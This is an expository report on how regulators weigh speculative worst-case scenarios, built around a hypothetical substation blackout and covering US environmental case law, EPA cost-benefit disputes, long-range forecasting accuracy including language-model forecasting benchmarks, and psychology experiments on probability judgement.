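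These cases help an objector only if the objection has some substance. Agencies must answer significant public comments, but in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) an appeals court held that they need not reply to "purely speculative" comments that state no factual or policy basis. An agency might lawfully ignore an objector who submits only the four-step story, but it would probably have to answer one who adds records of long-hidden flaws in similar equipment.

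### Foreseeable and speculative effects in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Agencies and courts have argued ever since about how far into the future and along a chain of causes the study must go.

In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required agencies that could not obtain important information to analyse the worst case and indicate how likely it was. In 1986 the council replaced this rule with one that required agencies to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These included low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, was not pure conjecture, and stayed within reason.

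In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that federal agencies did not have to analyse the worst case when a project's environmental effects were uncertain. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State, and the state's game department warned that the development could eventually cut the local deer herd by more than half. An appeals court told the Forest Service to obtain better information about the deer or analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the National Environmental Policy Act does not itself require a worst-case analysis, and the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to drop the requirement from its rules in 1986. The Council was concerned that worst-case analyses gave too much attention to highly speculative harms. Its 1986 rule still required agencies to discuss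 unlikely disasters, but on the basis of scientific opinion instead of conjecture.

This is a sensible threshold for admitting the blackout scenario, because it requires evidence that the chain of events could happen but not proof of its probability. However, it no longer applies across the government. Congress added the words "reasonably foreseeable" to the statute in 2023, and the council withdrew its regulations, including the passage on catastrophes, in 2025.

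*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) narrowed the review in another way. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its environmental study ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling upstream or the extra refining downstream. An appeals court found both effects foreseeable and threw out the approval. All eight participating Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from its own, even if its decision will foreseeably lead to those projects, and that courts should defer substantially to the agency's choice of how far its study should extend. Three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully reject the railway over what others might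 do with the oil.

More drilling is a foreseeable result of a railway built to carry oil, but the agency could leave it out of its study because other companies would do the drilling and other authorities would regulate it. Citing the case to show that an effect is too uncertain therefore misreads it, because even strong evidence might not have brought the drilling into the study.

### Worst cases presented as likely

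The Trump administration has accused its predecessor of setting the threshold for admitting evidence too loosely. Its main example, in the May 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, is RCP 8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate researchers have used widely. The scenario assumes more coal use by the end of the century than some estimates of recoverable coal. The administration objects to presenting this worst case as a likely outcome.

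According to Bergeson & Campbell's law firm summary, *president signs eo to restore gold standard for science*, the order says officials must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should also rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action. The openness requirement is hard to fault, but the restriction is weaker than it sounds because an official can call almost any scenario pertinent. The restriction also covers only excessive caution, although an assumption can just as easily be too optimistic.

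The dispute continued in August 2026, when the administration proposed changing how the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a 2023 federal report, treats its worst-case scenarios. UN scientists had said earlier that year that one worst-case scenario was not plausible, according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026). In Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026), experts question whether the change is necessary or objective, and whether it follows the procedures for influential scientific assessments. New evidence against an emissions scenario should lower its probability, but it does not rule out every severe outcome, because the climate may respond more strongly to lower emissions than scientists expect.

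### Benefits left out and savings counted

The opposite error is to drop an effect because its size is uncertain. Critics say the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this in its recent repeals. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) reports that in February 2026 EPA withdrew the finding behind its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and claimed more than $1.3 trillion in savings. In September it repealed much of the 2024 carbon rules for power plants and estimated the savings at over $300 billion (Jones, 2026; EPA, 2026).

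McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that the vehicle figure excludes all benefits of the standards. By one of the agency's own calculations, ending the standards could cost the country billions.

In 2025 the administration told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law requires it, because it considers the estimates too uncertain. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA also stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (soot and dust small enough to enter the lungs). It argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, and said it would keep estimating emissions but would not value the benefits until it trusted the modelling.

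A single figure for future deaths is falsely precise because it hides disagreements about the harm from low levels of pollution. Circular A-4's remedy for an uncertain estimate is to report a range rather than omit the number. A benefit described only in words adds exactly zero to the total. That zero is more precise than any of the estimates it replaces, and it is almost certainly wrong if the pollution does any harm.

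The savings are also predictions, because EPA had to forecast what vehicles would have cost for years to come with the standards in place. Circular A-4 calls for equal standards of evidence, which suggests that the agency should either report both sides as ranges or leave both out of the headline.

Critics have tried to supply the missing numbers. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, estimates in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that repealing the standards for light-duty vehicles and power plants will cause about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, in addition to the lost climate benefits. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports an analysis of EPA's case for the vehicle repeal. Correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors turned its projected net benefits into a net loss of $670 billion.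 Farber (2026) calls the claimed savings "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*.

The two estimates measure different things, so they should not be added together. The $780 billion estimate counts only harm and depends on the kind of health modelling EPA says it distrusts. The $670 billion estimate is a net figure that starts from EPA's own analysis, so it is harder for the agency to dismiss as a disagreement between models.

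EPA also argues that Congress never gave it the power to set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, a defence of the vehicle repeal that does not depend on any of these numbers. If courts accept that argument, the repeal could stand even if it costs more than it saves. The treatment of benefits would still matter elsewhere, since the administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.5 trillion, compared with a record $211.8 billion the year before.

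### The four-step scenario under each rule

The table classifies each rule by the decision it mainly settles. The environmental rules would apply only if the blackout counted as an environmental effect, so those rows show how the same test would work.

| Rule | What it mainly settles | Treatment of the blackout scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 (2003) | Weight, with a loose admission threshold for side effects | The agency reports a range or describes the scenario, unless it considers the scenario highly speculative |
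| Green Book (2026) | Weight | Officials may let a described blackout outweigh the $300 million, by judgement |
| Better Regulation Guidelines | Admission | The scenario enters if officials select it as significant, or as a foresight exercise without a probability |
| Gold Standard Science order | Admission | Officials leave it out if they find it highly unlikely and overly precautionary, unless it is pertinent or the law requires it |
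| Arbitrary-and-capricious test | Burden of proof | The challenger must show that the agency ignored evidence or reasoned badly |
| *Home Box Office* | Burden of proof | The objector must give a factual or policy basis before the agency has to reply |
| Environmental rule of 1986 | Admission | The scenario enters if credible science supports the chain of events |
| *Methow Valley* | Admission | The agency need not construct a worst case to fill gaps in its knowledge |
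| *Seven County* | Admission | The agency may leave out effects of separate projects, however foreseeable |
| EPA's practice on air pollution | Weight | The agency describes the blackout, and the total stays at $300 million |

*Seven County* is the hardest to apply here. The agency could argue that the makers of rival designs decide for themselves whether to close. The objector would answer that the rule itself prescribes the flawed equipment, so the blackout is not the effect of a separate project.

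In court, the burden of proof falls on whoever disagrees with the agency. If the agency adopts the rule and explains why it finds the blackout scenario too weak, the objector will struggle to overturn that judgement. The utilities that lose $300 million will face the same difficulty if the agency instead rejects the rule and cites engineering evidence for the blackout.

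## How accurate long-range predictions have been

Courts seldom ask how often an agency's earlier forecasts came true, but researchers have checked the accuracy of regulatory estimates and of forecasts about technology and political change. The longest forecasts they could score covered 25 years, less than half the time until the blackout in the substation scenario.

### Regulatory estimates and outcomes

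Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the actual costs of 28 rules with regulators' predictions. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3. An earlier version (1999) covers 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and gives more detail. It counts an estimate as accurate if the outcome fell within the agency's stated range or within 25% of its single figure.

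| What regulators estimated | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution reduction | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Some rules cost less than predicted because people found cheaper ways to comply. Regulators expected one limit on a chemical residue in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows. Other rules cost less because they achieved less than intended. Industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many firms did not fully comply, so workers also got less protection. An analyst who corrects only the cost estimate will make such a rule look better than it was.

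Later work found errors in estimates of both costs and benefits. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarised nine case studies with 34 comparisons. Ten cost estimates were too high, two were too low and none was accurate. For benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six too low and six accurate. Some of the errors were large. The price of biofuel credits, which gives an upper bound on the cost of the US renewable fuel standard, exceeded the official cost estimate by as much as 1,400% in 2013. A study of a rule against salmonella in eggs could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

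The cost results are less reliable than they look, because five of the ten overestimates come from one study of efficiency standards for household appliances and four from one study of state loans for water treatment. A flaw in either study's method would change much of the total. The appliance study, for example, attributed to the standards all the technical progress that the government's models had missed. Morgenstern describes only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits and draws no statistical conclusion from so few cases.

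The rules in these studies were not a random sample, either. Harrington and colleagues could use only rules whose actual costs someone had already studied in detail. They asked more than 50 experts for suggestions but could find no such study for several rules that the experts remembered as clear mistakes. Eight of their 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare in regulation as a whole but produce prices that economists can observe. Agencies had overestimated costs for seven of those eight. Morgenstern's project first tried to cover whole classes of rules, but the data were too poor, so it held competitions and picked proposals partly for their originality. As late as 2021, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, relied on studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how firms complied,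 but only some covered elements of the cost per unit.

An agency therefore has no reliable correction factor for its estimates. Even whether to adjust an estimate up or down depends on which past cases the agency compares it with. Governments usually underestimate the cost of their own building projects, and a study of rail transit in eight US cities found that local officials had also grossly overestimated ridership. The substation rule is a regulation, but it makes utilities buy equipment, so an analyst could defend comparing it with either past regulations or government building projects.

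For this rule, the choice matters less than the dispute over the blackout. If the true benefits were half the estimate, or $150 million, they would still slightly exceed the expected loss of $137 million at 30% per step and a 3% discount rate. At 50% per step, the expected loss is $1.06 billion, and no plausible correction to the $300 million benefit estimate would bring it that high.

### Forecasts over 25 years

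People who argue about long-range forecasting usually rely on anecdotes, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Anyone can list old predictions that look prescient or foolish. A proper experiment takes at least ten years, and old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score, and sometimes nobody collects the data needed to check them anymore.

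The best available test of long-range prediction is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists judged the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of change are rare, and were chosen to give the forecasters a fair chance of success.

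The forecasters' accuracy can be measured by the chance that they gave a higher probability to a case where the change happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on nuclear weapons over 25 years. Border changes were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 even over five years, and specialists did no better than generalists. The article attributes the high scores to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

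This is good evidence that some predictions hold up for decades, but the score depends only on the ranking. Suppose two of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons, and a forecaster had given those two a 60% chance and each of the others 30%. The ranking is perfect, yet the forecasts add up to about 31 new nuclear states. An agency can use a good ranking to decide which of several hazards to inspect first, but it needs the probability itself to calculate the expected loss from the blackout.

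### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, with forecasts for dates as late as 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people who have proved unusually accurate on short-range questions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The experts gave much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and debate did little to narrow the gap.

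When the Forecasting Research Institute followed up in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, describes large errors in both directions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
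| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did and climate technology to improve faster. Experts were more accurate on AI, and superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Across all the scored questions, the groups were about equally accurate, so the early results gave no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2100. They also gave no reason to prefer particular individuals' forecasts, because participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risks.

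This result could change, since it is based on only 38 questions and the next large batch resolves in 2030. For now, this track record gives no reason to dismiss either the experts' high estimates or the superforecasters' low ones.

The typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it did better than extending the trend.

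These results support starting from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases, but they don't support using "no change" to forecast rare disasters. An advisor that always predicted no national blackout would be right in nearly every year but would miss every blackout that happened.

### Language models against superforecasters

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

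The institute also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A program generates others from data such as economic statistics or records of armed conflict.

The gap between language models and superforecasters has closed quickly. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, about four months before the projected date, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*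 that several AI entries were roughly level with the superforecasters. These entries included systems that combine commercial language models with models trained specially for forecasting.

The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

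Another objection is that entrants can see the current market price on market questions, and copying it will usually earn a good score. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either, so this doesn't show that humans are still ahead. But it limits what the scores imply about predicting the blackout, because there is no market price to copy for an event sixty years away.

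Results on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were less favourable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 ordinary commercial models were close to the combined forecast of the site's users but well behind its professional forecasters. The comparison excluded systems built for forecasting.

All these tests cover short periods. The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, so even the oldest had been open for only about two years by the summer of 2026. One of the strongest AI entries is dated May 2026, so by August it had a record of about three months. An analyst can cite such a record as relevant evidence of a system's skill at forecasting next year's electricity demand, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting a blackout in sixty years.

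### Why skill over months does not establish skill over decades

Short-range forecasters depend heavily on recent news. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested models on events from May to August 2025 and gave them news articles published up to a month before each answer was known. The articles improved accuracy by 9% to 18%, but an AI advisor predicting a policy's effects 60 years ahead would have no news from shortly before the outcome.

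Even within those four months, the models tended to be less accurate about events further from their training data. We can't infer from that decline how accurate they would be after ten or sixty years, because forecasts of different things lose reliability at different rates.

A short record also contains almost no information about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives the blackout a 6.25% chance, spread evenly over sixty years, and another gives it 0.81%. For the coming year, their estimates are about 0.11% and 0.014%. If no blackout happens that year, both receive nearly perfect Brier scores, although their estimates differ almost eightfold. Under the objector's version, in which a flaw stays hidden for decades, the two forecasters would give the same estimates for the early years.

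More cases would make it easier to test a probability estimate. If an agency had followed 47 comparable scenarios for sixty years each and none had ended in disaster, it could reasonably doubt that such scenarios have a 6.25% chance of coming true, because at that rate the chance of 47 cases without a disaster is just under 5%. With ten cases the chance is 52%, so ten cases without a disaster would be very weak evidence against the 6.25% estimate.

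An agency could still use short-range tests to exclude poor forecasters. Members of the public did much worse in the tournament than the experts and superforecasters, and it would be strange to prefer a careless forecaster for a harder question. But the tests would not help it decide which of two good forecasters is right about year 60.

### Consistency checks

Analysts can test some properties of a forecast without waiting for the outcome. If an AI advisor says an event has a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the future holds. A consistency check looks for such contradictions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process:

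1. Take one or more forecasting questions.
2. Write further questions that have a fixed logical relation to them.
3. Put each question to the forecaster separately.
4. Compare the answers with the rule that they should obey, and measure how far they depart from it.

For example, suppose that in the blackout scenario an AI advisor gives a 50% chance that nearly all utilities adopt the common design, and a 50% chance that, if they do, rival designs disappear. Asked in a separate conversation for the chance that both steps happen, it answers 40%. The chances of the two steps multiply, so that answer should have been 25%.

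The size of the error can be measured in money. If the advisor must accept bets at its own odds, a trader can sell it a bet for 40 cents that pays $1 if both steps happen. The trader then spends 25 cents on a bet that pays 50 cents if the first step happens. If it does, the trader uses the 50 cents to buy a bet that pays $1 if the second step happens too. The trader can now cover the $1 bet whatever happens, and keeps 15 cents.

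Paleka and colleagues base one of their two measures on a guaranteed profit of this kind, with a market whose prices move as people trade. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the violation is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The violation is zero when p and q, the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite, add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%. A violation of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of these checks.

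The study compared these violations with accuracy for forecasters built on eight language models. It used one set of questions from forecasting websites and another generated from news articles, all resolved by August 2024. A correlation near 1 would mean that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
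| Three steps | The same rule with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |

Only the two-step check had a correlation with accuracy above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. The correlation for the three-step check varied less between the two sets. Both checks resemble the calculation behind the blackout scenario, so they are the natural choice for an agency. But the study tested few models, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the correlation. The study also measured accuracy only over months. It includes 3,000 checks on questions that run until 2028, but nobody can calculate the correlation for those yet.

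Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks used to make the adjustments, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or predict real outcomes more accurately.

Training a model to forecast had mixed effects on its consistency. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, and its forecasts became clearly more accurate. They then ran the consistency checks that extend to 2028. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on the two measures of violation, but its detailed results show 15% and 4%. On the betting measure, violations fell by 15% for the two-step rule and 3% for the three-step rule, but rose by 46% for opposites. An agency that tested only opposites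 would have concluded that the training made the model less consistent.

### Why a consistent forecaster can still be wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the test for opposites without knowing anything, but fails the two-step check because 50% of 50% is 25%. This may be one reason the two-step check is more informative.

Passing every consistency check would not settle the blackout dispute. An advisor that gives each of the four steps a 50% chance and the whole scenario 6.25% is consistent, and so is one that gives each step 30% and the whole scenario 0.81%. The rules of probability determine only whether a forecaster's estimates fit together, so judging which estimates are more accurate requires evidence about substations.

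For the same reason, a failed check doesn't show the agency which answer to change. The advisor that gave 50% for each of two steps and 40% for both together could lower the 40% to 25%, or keep it and raise each step to about 63%. If it then treated all four steps alike, the first correction would give the scenario a probability of 6.25% and the second 16%. People's answers can also shift when someone describes an event in parts, so the agency should record both the combined estimate and the estimates for each step before it tries to reconcile them.

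### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters have a reason to be careful if they expect to be scored, but this incentive is weaker for a question about year 60, because they may have died or forgotten the forecast by the time the outcome is known. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's answers in place of the outcome. The organiser recruits two separate panels and rewards the members of each for predicting the other's median forecast. If the panels cannot communicate, the best way to predict that median is often to study the evidence carefully, since the other panel is likely to do the same.

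The method fails if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose two panels of engineers learned from the same manual that testing always finds flaws in control equipment within ten years. Both panels give the blackout a 1% chance and earn the full reward. One engineer has found records of flaws that stayed hidden for thirty years, and thinks the chance is 6%. She expects the other panel to answer 1%, so she earns more by answering 1% than by answering 6%. Asking people to share their evidence before they answer would help only if someone on each panel has noticed the problem.

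The risk is greater with language models, because two panels of copies of one model would predict each other's answers very well whether or not the model was right. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so their agreement on a long-range question, such as the risk from AI itself, may reflect their common sources. An agency could test for this by asking the models questions that have known answers but were not in their training data, and counting how often they all make the same mistake.

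## Experiments on how vivid scenarios change people's judgment

An agency without a long record of similar blackouts has to ask people for a probability, and their answers can depend on how the question describes the event. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s. Their experiments concern at least four separate effects, some of which have held up much better than others, though people often reduce the results to the single claim that vivid stories seem more probable than dry ones. Vividness here means the concreteness, detail and emotional force of a description, as distinct from the evidence it contains.

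| Effect | What people do | Example from the substation case |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Rate an event with a cause attached as more probable than the event alone | "A hidden flaw causes a national blackout" gets a higher probability than "a national blackout" |
| Imagination and explanation effects | Rate an outcome as more probable after picturing or explaining it | An engineer writes out how a flaw could spread, then raises her estimate |
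| Unpacking | Give a higher total when the question lists the ways an event could happen | "A software error, a failed part or any other flaw" gets a higher probability than "a flaw" |
| Probability neglect | React to how bad an outcome feels and hardly at all to its probability | Voters demand the same precautions at 0.81% as at 6.25% |

### The conjunction fallacy

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, and judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates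 (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

Other questions produced smaller differences. Forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in US oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a similar test, students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

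Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how probable an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how probable it is that both will happen. A diplomatic break seems fairly likely if Soviet tanks have entered Poland, and this higher probability raises people's estimate that both events will occur. Answers to a question about a health survey support this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question instead paired one man's heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, which could not help to explain it.

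In Istanbul, each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. The first group may simply not have thought of Poland, and could have raised its estimate for good reason if someone had mentioned it. This objection doesn't apply to the health survey, where the same person saw both statements, or to an experiment with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Fifty-nine people chose between betting on the sequence red, green, red, red, red and betting on the same sequence followed by a green. The longer sequence can win only if the shorter one does, but 63% preferred it, presumably because its colours are closer to the die's usual mix. Choosing a bet also didn't require people to interpret the word "probable", which some critics think people in such experiments merely understand differently.

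Tversky and Kahneman defend the Istanbul design as more realistic because a political analyst rarely sees a scenario next to its bare outcome. An agency that receives the objector's four-step story is in the same position as the second group. If the story inflated the engineers' estimate by the same factor as mentioning the invasion of Poland inflated the estimates in Istanbul, a probability of 0.81% would become 2.7%. At a 3% discount rate, the expected loss would rise from $137 million to about $460 million, and the rule would fail because of how the objector had described the risk.

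### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. This changed their predictions about whether the team would play in a major bowl game, but not about how many games it would win or lose. Students who also explained the imagined outcome gave about the same answers as those who only imagined it.

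In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) measured in more detail how explaining a possible relationship affects people's estimates of it. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's four answers on a test of risk-taking. Both men had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the data contained no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then wrote why such a relationship might exist, or why it might not. Afterwards, all the students estimated the true relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) through 7 (none) to 13 (highly positive), and also as a correlation.

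| What the students explained | Average rating | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Why risk-takers would do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why risk-taking would make no difference | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers would do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |

The students had all seen the same data, and those at the two extremes were about equally confident. Someone influenced in this way may therefore feel no doubt to warn them. The effect can also last. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people still had more confidence in a theory a week after explaining it.

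Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed such experiments and proposed a reason for the results. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they change what evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and they pay less attention to alternatives. If Koehler is right, a careful reviewer faces the same risk as a gullible one. To check whether the third step of the blackout scenario could lead to the fourth, an engineer has to suppose that a flaw has gone unnoticed for decades, and this alone could make her think it more likely that one will.

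The effect reverses when an outcome is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) is a chapter based on an experiment from 1985. People who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. Schwarz (2005) describes a related result, in which people who recalled many of their own risky behaviours judged themselves to be at lower risk than people who recalled only a few. Those asked for many apparently took the difficulty of completing a long list as a sign that they were fairly safe.

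The steps of the blackout scenario differ in this respect. Dark streets and hospitals on emergency power are much easier to picture than the gradual loss of engineers who understand a rival design. An analyst could overestimate the last step and underestimate the second, and the two errors might not cancel out.

### Unpacking an event into its possibilities

The objector's story connects its steps with "and", while unpacking replaces a general description with a list connected by "or". "A blackout from a software error, a failed component or any other cause" describes the same event as "a blackout", so it should get the same probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that it often gets a higher one, because people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves.

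In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If H is the event in question and A is its alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A)).

Suppose an engineer gives "a flaw in the common design causes a national blackout" a support of 2, and "no such blackout" a support of 98. Her estimate is 2%. Then someone asks her separately about a software error, a failed component and any other flaw, and she gives each a support of 1.5. The total is now 4.5, and her estimate rises to 4.5 ÷ 102.5, or 4.4%, although she has learned nothing about substations. Listing the ways operators could prevent a blackout would lower her estimate. If this raised the support for "no such blackout" from 98 to 147, her estimate would fall to 3%.

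Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", while the other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

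In a second test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv each judged one possible outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes would happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The doctors gave too much weight to whichever outcome the question named. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his stay in hospital or die there, the two averages added up to 99%. The excess disappeared when the alternative was just as specific, so people don't simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about.

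Unpacking an event, or listing specific ways it could happen, does not always make people judge it more likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect when the list contained typical examples and lower estimates when it contained unusual ones. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which listing the details often made an event seem less likely, especially if people already had those details in mind. They suggest that a longer description is harder to process, and that people treat this difficulty as evidence against the event.

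The original finding is therefore real but depends on which possibilities are listed. The effect seems strongest when the list reminds people of something plausible that they had overlooked. An objector who unpacks the blackout into a dozen unlikely failures might lower the agency's estimate.

### Strong feelings and small probabilities

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested probability neglect with pleasant outcomes instead of frightening ones. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the chosen prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When there was only a 1% chance of receiving it, 70% did. They inferred that a small probability reduces the appeal of money much more than that of an emotional experience.

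With 20 people in each group, the difference came to just seven people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave 7,218 people the same choice. In that study, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a very small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as a failure.

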